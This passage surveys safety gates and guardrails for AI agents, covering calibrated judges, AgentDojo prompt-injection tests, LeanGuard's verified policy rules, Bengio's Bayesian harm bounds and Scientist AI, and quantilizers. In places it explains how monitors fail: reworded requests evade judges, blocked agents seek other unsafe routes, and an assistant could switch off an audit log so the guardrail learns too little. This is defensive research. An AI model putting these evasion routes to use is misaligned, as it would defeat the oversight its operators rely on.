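The rule about personal data is a safety property, but no database lists which emails contain personal data. The gate has to use a *judge*, a classifier or language model that scores each proposed action for risk. The gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold.

A judge can cause the gate to allow a violation (a *miss*) or stop a harmless action (a *false block*). Lowering the judge's threshold for blocking reduces misses but adds false blocks. For any fixed information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and combining judges that all use the same information can't reduce it further.

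To choose the threshold, a designer can use conformal calibration, as for the pouring robot, with known violations in place of recorded spills. Suppose the designer accepts a miss rate of 1%. The judge scores 99 known violations, and the designer sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it comes below all the others, and so gets through, is therefore at most 1%. In general, with *n* known violations and an accepted miss rate δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

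*k* = (*n* + 1)δ, rounded down.

With 98 or fewer known violations, *k* is zero for a 1% miss rate, so the gate blocks everything. Even with 99, the method doesn't guarantee a limit on false blocks. If one known violation looks innocent, its low score sets the threshold, and the gate may block much of the agent's ordinary work.

A 1% miss rate also gives less protection than it seems to. If an agent makes 100 violating attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

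1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the total risk across all 100 attempts below 1%, this method needs a miss rate of 0.01% per attempt, which requires at least 9,999 known violations. Ray's alternative is to calibrate on whole runs of the agent instead of single actions. This avoids the factor of 100, but the recorded runs must resemble future runs from beginning to end.

### Errors that go together

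Misses are often not independent. If a tool for removing personal data misses a name, it will probably miss it again on a second pass. If each pass fails 10% of the time, two independent passes would leave the name in 1% of cases, but two identical passes would leave it in 10%.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the highest risk compatible with the known error rates, whatever the connections between errors. In their example, an agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of being sensitive, using a tool that fails 10% of the time. It then merges the result with another file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and emails the merged file to an outsider. If all these events are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the risk of a leak is

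0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, and only when the other file is harmless. The risk is then 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks emails at a 30% risk would block this one only if it used the worst-case figure.

Judging each fact separately can be a bigger mistake. Suppose an outgoing request draws on two messages, and a classifier gives them a 45% and a 25% chance of containing company secrets. A gate that checks each message against a 50% threshold clears both. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if the two events are independent, and may be as high as 70% if they are not.

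Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their method on 197 recorded sequences of shell commands with a risk limit of 20%. It caught every sequence whose worst-case risk was over the limit. A method that assumed independence caught 60% of them, and the best gate with separate thresholds caught 72%. The test shows that the calculation works, but it doesn't show that real detectors are good enough, because the probabilities were random numbers. On long runs that combine many files, the worst-case risk can approach 100% even when each risk is small, and the gate then blocks everything.

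### Twenty-three judges

Ray had 23 judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.5, score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to divert an agent from its user's task. Of these instructions, 97 came from users and 35 from attackers. Given one instruction of each kind, the judges scored the attacker's higher in 66% to 86% of cases, and larger models were not consistently better.

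Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the data and tested it on the other half. For a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates had to block everything, because half of the data contained only 17 or 18 violations and calibrating for that rate requires at least 19. This result therefore does not measure the quality of the judges. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the attackers' instructions and blocked 78% of the users' instructions.

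The judges saw each instruction without its context, which often determines whether an action is allowed. In another test, Ray paired identical tool calls, one requested by the user and the other by an untrusted source, so a judge that sees only the calls cannot tell which one is authorised. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in nearly all of the 123 pairs, while one with 3 billion did little better than chance.

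Calibration also holds only for violations like the known ones. When Ray changed the text that the judges read, but not the underlying request, the miss rates of eight of eleven judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Harmless changes can also cause false blocks. When *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrote tool calls as equivalent shell commands, one specialised guard's false-block rate rose by 37.8 points, although Google's Gemini hardly changed its verdicts.

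### What an agent does after a block

When a gate blocks an action, the agent does something else next, and recordings of an agent that had no gate don't contain that next action. A designer therefore can't reliably estimate the gate's effect by counting the violations that the judge catches in those recordings and subtracting them from the total.

Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings can fill the gap in general. Two agents can behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge, but respond differently when a gate blocks their first action. One finishes harmlessly, while the other may attempt a new violation. A gate that must prevent every violation can then leave the first agent alone but has to block the second again. Because the two agents' recordings are the same, the designer can't tell from them which agent they have.

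Ray therefore ran a small agent on AgentDojo with and without gates, 949 times for each condition.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but it also interfered considerably with the agent's work. On office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

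In a second set of 389 matched runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was on. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Ray attributes the additional successful attacks to blocks that led the agent to take a different series of actions.

What an agent does after a gate blocks it seems to depend on whether the block was correct. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a gate blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. The gate also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent never achieved the authorised result in any of those runs. These numbers are small, but *AgentGuard* (2026) found a similar problem among coding agents. In 55 of 300 runs with learned guardrails, the agent became less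 useful on harmless work, mainly because it gave up on feasible tasks after a guardrail intervened. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that other agents persist, looking for another unsafe route once a gate has blocked the direct one.

### Gates made of written rules

A gate doesn't need a judge when it can use a database to check whether an action follows a rule. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short programs to check an airline agent's bookings against company policy. One of them allows a cancellation only if the reservation is eligible based on the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken.

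The airline's software in this test carries out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in a wrong state with no error message. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test. Blocking forbidden actions also made the agent more useful here, because a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail. Similar gates didn't help in a shop whose software already rejected forbidden requests.

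A rule that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage check blocked 42 and was right about only two. Reddy and colleagues also let a call go ahead if the gate crashes, which avoids some false blocks but makes the gate unsound.

### LeanGuard

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a stricter gate in the proof-checking language Lean. They took the written policies for customer-service agents at a shop, an airline and a phone company, and turned the parts about tool calls into 45 rules. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring an agent to read a record before changing it, or by allowing it to exchange an order only once.

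The gate looks up the facts in the company's database instead of relying on the agent's account of them. If a rule requires the customer's consent, the gate accepts only a recorded confirmation of that exact action, not the agent's claim that the customer agreed. Each confirmation works once. If a necessary fact is missing, the gate blocks the call.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that every call the gate allows satisfies the rules as written. The proof assumes that the facts are correct and that every call with consequences passes through the gate. It does not show that the rules express the company's policy.

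The tests covered five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. After blocking an action, the gate either gave a bare refusal or added feedback that named the broken rule and suggested what to do.

| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that an AI judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

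The zeros follow from the design, since the gate executes only what its rules allow. The drop in completion is more informative. The 3.8-point drop with bare refusals is statistically significant, but the 1.8-point drop with feedback is not. Most of the drop came from the shop, where completion fell by about eight points even with feedback. Two of the rules are stricter than the written policies, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped.

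Feedback helped the agents recover. They met the missing requirement and completed the blocked action in 9.1% of cases after feedback, compared with 5.5% after bare refusals. Most blocked actions never went ahead, which is often correct because the policy may rule them out altogether.

The gate can also search for a permitted call close to the blocked one, much as a robot's safety filter picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one. If an account has used 60 units of its 100-unit budget, the search can reduce a request for 70 units to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Among 252 blocked calls whose only fault was a wrong value, the search found a provably permitted alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran it after the experiment, so the agents never received the corrections.

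### The price of a read-only agent

A second test exposed the agents to attacks in seven areas, including medicine, finance and travel. Here the gate let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the attacker gives the agent instructions directly, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, which reach the agent through material it reads, it fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

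Much of this loss comes from the permissions rather than the method. About half of the harmless tasks lost were medical ones in which the gate refused to register the patient, so no later step could work. Most of the others needed a booking, a trade or some other change that the agent had no permission to make. At the phone company, whose harmless tasks rarely involve changes, success on them stayed at 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Where the work consists of making changes, a read-only agent resembles the parked grid car, and its low attack rate is little evidence of how safe a useful agent would be.

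### What the written rules leave out

With the gate on, 289 attacks in the second test still succeeded. The gate let through no database changes in these attacks, and in 158 of them it let through no tool calls at all. The harm was in what the agent told people, such as a false diagnosis or a wrong amount on a bill. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, as does *NOMOS* (2026), a similar gate that a program compiles from written policies. A designer could treat each message as an action and check it too, but a fallible judge would have to decide whether a diagnosis is false.

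In the customer-service test, the AI judge compared the agents' actions with the full written policies and flagged 88 runs with feedback, although every call in them had satisfied the 45 rules. Sankar and colleagues reviewed these runs and found that some of the flags were wrong. For instance, the judge flagged 18 roaming activations because it missed a record that the customer was abroad.

Other complaints exposed errors in the facts the gate relied on. Another language model simulated the screen where customers confirm an action, and it sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly. In some cases, the customer had agreed to a payment only up to a limit, but the model left the limit out of the record. The gate then correctly applied its rule to consent the customer had not given.

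The remaining complaints were about actions that no rule covered. Agents exchanged an order before collecting all the items that the customer wanted to exchange, exceeded a limit on total extra mobile data, or passed a customer to a human colleague too early. A rule for the data limit would be easy to add, because the limit applies to a running total, like the spending cap. A transfer is too early if the agent could still have solved the problem itself, which no database records.

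## Bounding the chance of harm when the true world is unknown

A gate's written rules don't help when no database records the fact that matters, and a judge's error rates hold only for cases like those it has already seen. Another approach is to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, given everything observed so far, and block the action unless that probability is below an accepted limit. However, the probability depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain. The probabilistic shields described earlier assume that the model's probabilities are correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on the probability of harm that hold even when nobody knows which model is correct.

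### Theories and a harm variable

They start from a list of *theories*. Each theory is a complete world model that gives a probability for every possible observation, and one of them is true. Before any data arrive, each theory has a *prior*, a probability that expresses how plausible it is. After the data arrive, it has a *posterior*, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

prior × probability of the data if the theory is true.

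Suppose the grid car is again at *d* = 3, *v* = 2, on a road where it may slide one cell too far when it moves at speed 2 or more. Its program would keep the speed at 2, which leads to a crash only if the car slides on this move. There are three theories about the road.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a slide, and so of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Icy | 0.1 | 0.4 |

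New observations change the posteriors. If the car makes a move at speed 2 on an open stretch of the same road and slides, the posterior of "icy" rises from 0.1 to 0.86. If it doesn't slide, the posterior falls to 0.06.

Harm is a yes-or-no variable, H, and every theory gives a probability of H for each action. H needs no formal definition, because theories can differ about what counts as harm as well as about physics. For example, one theory may count severe distress as an injury and another may not, and both can remain candidates until the data favour one of them. Choosing between them this way requires a source of data about harm, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

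A guardrail then rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The obvious estimate is the average over the theories, weighted by their posteriors:

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.047.

With a threshold of 0.05, this guardrail lets the car keep speed 2. If the posteriors are reasonable, that figure is right for a long series of similar decisions on different roads. But if this road is icy, the true risk is 0.4, eight times the threshold.

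### A cautious theory for independent data

The first bound uses the *cautious theory*, which is the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. For the car, the products are 0.0006, 0.006 and 0.04, so the cautious theory is "icy". The guardrail uses that theory's estimate of 0.4 and rejects the move.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the cautious theory's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, that no two theories on the list are identical, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. The cautious theory is the one with the highest product of posterior and harm estimate, so once its posterior is no higher than the true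 theory's, its harm estimate must be at least as high.

The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and with less than that the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.05 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while a rival has a posterior of 0.95 and predicts harm with probability 0.05. Multiplying each posterior by its theory's harm probability gives 0.045 for the true theory and 0.0475 for the rival, so the guardrail selects the rival and estimates the risk of harm at 5% when it is actually 90%.

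### A set of credible theories for dependent data

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its own choices affect what it observes. A car that never exceeds speed 1 learns nothing about slides at speed 2, so the true theory may never become more probable than rival theories, however long the car drives.

The second bound therefore uses a set of credible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if

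its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time, provided that

α < δ × prior of the true theory.

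The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. After each observation, the expected next value of this inverse is never higher than its current value. The same is true of a gambler's capital in a fair or unfavorable game, which has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior, and the theory stays in the set as long as its posterior stays above α. The 5% covers the agent's whole future, so the designer doesn't take on a new 5% risk with each action.

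For the car, "icy" has a posterior of 0.1, so it counts when α = 0.05 but not when α = 0.2.

| Estimate | Probability of harm | Verdict with a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.047 | Allow |
| Cautious theory | 0.4 | Reject |
| Highest in the credible set, α = 0.05 | 0.4 | Reject |
| Highest in the credible set, α = 0.2 | 0.02 | Allow |

With α = 0.2, the cautious estimate is lower than the plain average, because the average still gives "icy" some weight. The theorem offers little protection at that setting. If the three theories began with equal priors, α = 0.2 requires δ above 0.6, so the guarantee holds with probability below 40%. Even with α = 0.05, that probability is below 85%.

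With a longer list of theories, α has to be far smaller. If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The guardrail then has to consider every theory with a posterior probability above 1 in 20,000. If, under one such theory, the car's brakes are about to fail and it will crash whatever it does, the guardrail would reject every move, including braking.

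Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that more data might not rule out every theory that wrongly predicts harm from harmless actions, because some simple ones may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset. They do not bound how much such theories would hamper an agent, but suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate what is harmless.

### The exploding bandit

The test of the guardrails used a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had a visible list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both its own list and a single hidden list of the same kind had a one. The 1,024 possible hidden lists were the theories, all with the same prior.

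If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was about the average reward expected from the best arm, so the highest-reward arms tended to be the most dangerous. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost none with a strict threshold, many with a threshold of 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
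| Average over theories | None with a strict threshold, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut it |
| Cautious theory | Few | Low |

With intermediate values of α, the credible set did slightly better or slightly worse than the plain average, but those values are far outside the theorem's range. Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence again requires α below about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail hardly lets the agent act.

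Explosions occurred even with perfect knowledge of the true theory, because the threshold applies to each action separately and the risk accumulates. With a 10% risk at each of 25 steps, the chance of an explosion is about 93%.

In a separate test, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compared the credible set's estimates with the true risks. With larger values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but for actions with a true risk of 50%, they were usually too low. Less dangerous actions, for which a low estimate matters less, raised the overall rate.

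### Harm that nobody records

Data about harm come from a recording process that can fail. Suppose two theories differ only in whether H means that harm occurred or that someone recorded harm. The first theory is correct, but while the records are accurate, both predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour it. If a harm then goes unrecorded, the data favour the
second theory.

Suppose an office assistant could switch off the audit log and then email a confidential file. The "occurred" theory gives this plan a 90% probability of harm, and the "recorded" theory gives it zero. If their posteriors are 0.01 and 0.99, the weighted average probability of harm is 0.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the plan. No harm then appears in the log. The "occurred" theory gave that result a probability of only 10%, so its odds relative to the "recorded" theory fall tenfold, and the guardrail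 is even more permissive next time. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the data no longer come from the theory it is meant to protect.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest preventing the first failure. Until a record is wrong, a small enough α probably keeps both theories in the credible set. If the "occurred" theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the assistant when it first tries to switch off the log. This doesn't help if the log fails by itself.

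A related problem affects any system that learns from people's judgements. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from incorrect code. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data include no such code.

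Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may produce an AI that imitates the evaluator, unless something besides the AI's score favours an honest AI. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn, every AI that scores as well as possible will imitate those mistakes. They add that their results also cover systems that only make predictions, such as the one Bengio now proposes.

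### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

The 2024 bounds assume that the posteriors are computed honestly. In practice a neural network would compute them, and a capable network might have goals of its own and distort its answers to serve them. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, attributes this danger to training that rewards models for pleasing people. Such training teaches them to care about the effects of what they say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's alternative, the *Scientist AI Predictor*, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the posterior given a fixed dataset.

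The dataset records measurements and proved theorems as facts, and almost everything else as claims that someone made. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards. The Predictor has to explain why people write such things, which is supposed to stop it from adopting the beliefs and goals in the text. A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that could account for each record, and these must include the possibility that the claim is true.

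Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a set limit or more. This makes the guardrail sensitive to rare harms. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by 0.69, but one that raises it from 40% to 50% increases them by only 0.41. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds a hundred times as much risk.

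The design also uses a single averaged estimate instead of the highest estimate in a credible set, so it gives up the 2024 paper's protection against an unlikely theory that turns out to be true. And it assumes that silence is safer, which is not always the case.

### Training that ignores consequences

The central rule is that training must not reward a predictor for the effects its answers would have. Suppose developers release several predictors of bank failures and keep the one with the best record. A forecast of failure can cause a run that makes the bank fail, so the developers may be selecting for the power to cause runs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rule this out by training the Predictor on a fixed dataset and letting the results of its forecasts enter only a later dataset, as ordinary records.

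The Predictor may still predict the effects of its answers. A forecast should remain correct after people have read it, and there may be more than one such forecast. For example, if forecasting a 2% chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm and forecasting a 95% chance starts a run, both forecasts are accurate. Ordinary code outside the Predictor then chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

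Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also try to define the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. If two futures are mirror images and equally likely beforehand, training must not favour a predictor that leads to one over a predictor that leads to the other. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor that respects the symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 in the same way. It can still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that their formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

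### The theorem about dangerous predictors

Training is imperfect, so it never quite reaches the ideal posterior. It might stop at a predictor that is slightly wrong in a dangerous way. The theorem calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a fixed limit, compared with never answering. It sorts predictors into bands with a similar training error and states that, at every stage of training,

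probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

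The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the strength of the bound depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that C is small because training gives no direct signal towards harm, and that R is small because the harms in question require many errors in the same direction. They imagine a chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation, while the Predictor approves every message. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. They call the number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

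They exclude a good deal from the guarantee:

- harm from honest mistakes that don't add up to a pattern
- misuse of honest answers by people
- hostile queries and instructions hidden in documents
- a dataset or prior that someone has designed to cause harm
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors that interact
- dangers that the data don't reveal, since the posterior defines what counts as dangerous

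The argument for a small R also doesn't work for harms that take only one error. A single tool call can delete a customer database, and one bad move can crash the grid car. The theorem mainly concerns slow and deliberate harms, such as an AI system gradually escaping human control.

A separate assumption is that the guardrail would be safe if it used the ideal posterior. This can fail because small permitted increases in the odds of harm can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulate, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%.

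LawZero presents *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case. The case holds only under certain conditions, three of which deserve particular scrutiny.

### Is the truth on the list?

Both 2024 bounds fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose an action causes harm half the time, but the only theories are that it does so 40% or 60% of the time. Each harmful result multiplies the odds of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each harmless one divides them by 1.5. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this the posterior never settles down. With equal priors and α = 0.05, a surplus of eight harmless results removes the 60% theory from the credible set. The bound is then 40%, although the true risk is 50%.

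The Predictor's design avoids a prior of zero by including every causal model that can be written in natural language, mathematics or code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the design, favours shorter theories among those that fit the data. If each additional bit halves the prior, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. Having 95% confidence in the credible set would then require α below about 4 × 10⁻³², and a theory of the actual world would probably need more than 100 bits. So the 2024 theorem can fail to give useful protection even when the true theory is included.

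### Can anything compute the posterior?

A computer could exactly update the probabilities of all 1,024 theories in the bandit example. For a set of theories broad enough to cover the open world, it can only approximate the posterior, usually with a neural network or by sampling. Sampling tends to miss the low-probability theories that a cautious guardrail needs. For example, a theory with a posterior probability of 0.00005 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 10,000 samples. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and list both as open problems.

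They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. The 2026 paper assumes that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on all but a shrinking share of the questions that come up in use. An agent that chooses its actions to get past the guardrail may raise mostly questions from that share. Similarly, the learned filters rarely failed on random states but failed more often against a skilled opponent.

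### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R weakens if one mistake can cause many errors, which then look coordinated even though nothing coordinates them. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 treats any warmly worded advice as harmless. If this is enough for the chatbot to harm its users, at least one predictor in 10,000 is dangerous, far more than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognise that their estimate of rarity fails if harmful errors coincide with common kinds of error, but they argue that training would penalise a mistake with such wide effects. It probably would, but R is the largest share in any band, including bands with a high training error.

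The guardrail's rule has a similar weakness. If a predictor gives the same probability of harm whether or not an answer goes out, the calculated increase is zero and the guardrail withholds nothing. An untrained network whose estimates are all close to 50% does roughly this. Its own answers would be too uninformative to do much damage, but if the guardrail used its estimates to screen a capable chatbot, every message would get through. An absolute limit on the probability of harm would fix this.

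Nobody can calculate C or R for a real network. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The result by Friedl and colleagues is also a problem for the Predictor, which might learn to predict what people would record instead of what is true. LawZero answers that facts explain the data more simply than a separate account of what each person says, so a preference for simple theories should favour the honest predictor. That may well be right for chemistry, where one fact about a compound explains thousands of reports. It is less obvious for harms that people consistently overlook, because the simplest explanation of a dataset with no reports of harm is that there was no harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe the problem as only partly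 solved.

### Criticism and implementation

Most published criticism concerns the earlier proposal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises three main objections. First, an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a plan that includes building a dangerous agent. Second, a system that only observes can't distinguish causes from correlations without further assumptions. Third, a model trained on human writing may learn to play malicious characters.

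The 2026 paper offers an answer to each of these objections. The guardrail is meant to withhold the dangerous plan, but it must first detect the danger. The dataset can include other people's experiments, and code outside the Predictor can look up more information, but the paper has to assume that the data will reveal enough about causes. Recording text as claims addresses the third objection, provided the separation works in practice.

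The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it states requirements for the program that separates facts from claims without supplying one. LawZero would have to build the Predictor without starting from an existing language model, and some critics expect the system to arrive too late to matter. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to estimate the risk of actions proposed by other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and to block those above a threshold.

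## Guarantees that do not need the safe set

Every guardrail so far checks an action using a safe set, a written rule or an estimated probability of harm. An agent that has none of these can still act with a guarantee if it has something else, such as a few actions it knows are safe or a person it can ask.

### Expanding from a safe start

Suppose engineers want to tune a drone's controller by flying the drone with different settings. Some settings make it crash, and the engineers don't know which, but they know one cautious setting that works. In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems like this. It keeps a list of settings it can show to be safe, tests only those, and uses each result to add more.

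This works only if similar settings have similar effects. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) gives a simple rule of this kind. Let the safety margin be a number that is negative when the drone crashes. If a test of setting *a* gives a measured margin *y*, the rule adds setting *a*′ to the safe list when

*y* − E − L × |*a* − *a*′| ≥ 0

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the most that the margin can change per unit of the setting.

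For example, let E = 0.5 and L = 1, and suppose a test of setting 2 gives a margin of 2.5. The true margin is then at least 2, so every setting from 0 to 4 is safe. A test of setting 4 gives 1.5, which extends the list to 5. A test of setting 5 gives 0.6, which extends it only to 5.1, and after that the list hardly grows.

Suppose settings between 6 and 7 make the drone crash, but settings from 8 to 10 are safe and make it fly best. With a single dial, the algorithm must certify every setting between its starting set and 8 before it can reach 8. It never does, because a correct value of L prevents it from certifying the settings that crash. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adds that a poor starting set combined with cautious exploration may leave the search stuck near where it began.

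SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each untested setting a predicted margin and a range of uncertainty, which is usually wider further from the tested settings. A setting counts as safe if even the worst value in that range is acceptable. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapts SafeOpt to drones, the algorithm considers safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and next tests the one whose performance is most uncertain.

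If the smoothness assumption is right, every test is safe with high probability. If the margin in the example can really change by 2 per unit, the first test shows only that settings 1 to 3 are safe, and the drone may crash at 4. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) illustrates the same problem with Gaussian processes, where invalid uncertainty ranges can put unsafe settings on the safe list.

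The assumption is hard to get right because the drone probably behaves least smoothly in the settings that seemed too risky to test. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that a single smoothness limit for the whole range, even a correct one, can therefore make the search too cautious. Its algorithm instead estimates smoothness from the data, separately for each neighbourhood. This estimate must still hold at the edge of the tested area, where the next tests take place.

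*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes how to reach separate safe regions by judging settings by the optimistic end of the range of predictions. This weakens the guarantee, so each test is safe only with a chosen probability. By the paper's formula, this optimistic bound is higher than the average prediction only if that probability is below 50%. The method could suit a robot only if it can fall without breaking.

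*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that SafeOpt also assumes a decision has no lasting effect on the system's state. Each test flight starts afresh, so the method is better suited to tuning than to an agent whose actions change what it can do next.

### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

An agent may have no safe starting point but plenty of examples of how people do the task. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor. It starts from a *base distribution* *p*, which might give each action the probability that a trusted person would take it. The quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to a chosen share *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to *p*.

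The agent can therefore never take an action with a probability above *p*(*a*)/*q*. If P(*a*) is the agent's probability of action *a*, and *c*(*a*) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ P(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If the trusted person causes a disaster with probability 10⁻⁶ and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 10⁻⁴. The designer doesn't have to say what counts as a disaster, because the bound holds for every possible cost.

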